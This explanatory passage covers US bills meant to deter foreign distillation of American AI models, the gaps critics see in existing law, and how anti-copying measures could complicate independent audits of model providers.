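American lawmakers are trying to restrict what outsiders can do with a model's answers, in response to the distillation campaigns of 2026. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, House bill 8283, would target foreign companies that copy American models. In July, the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) that the House had passed an anti-distillation bill. But House bill 8283 had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the government to pass it and to impose trade sanctions on the laboratories involved.

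*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a second, bipartisan bill that would have NIST, the US standards agency, develop guidance on countering distillation. Supporters of new legislation argue that existing laws are poorly suited to the problem. According to the Chinese report, prosecutors can rarely reach suspects abroad under computer-misuse law, and a company suing over trade secrets would struggle to prove that its model's answers gave a rival a particular ability.

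Restrictions on copying could also make audits harder, because software that detects copying can flag auditors by mistake. A law or guideline could exempt registered researchers, but the provider would then know which accounts were testing it. An auditor who wants to know what ordinary customers get therefore also needs protection for unannounced tests, perhaps by registering with a regulator that keeps the accounts secret from the provider until the audit ends.
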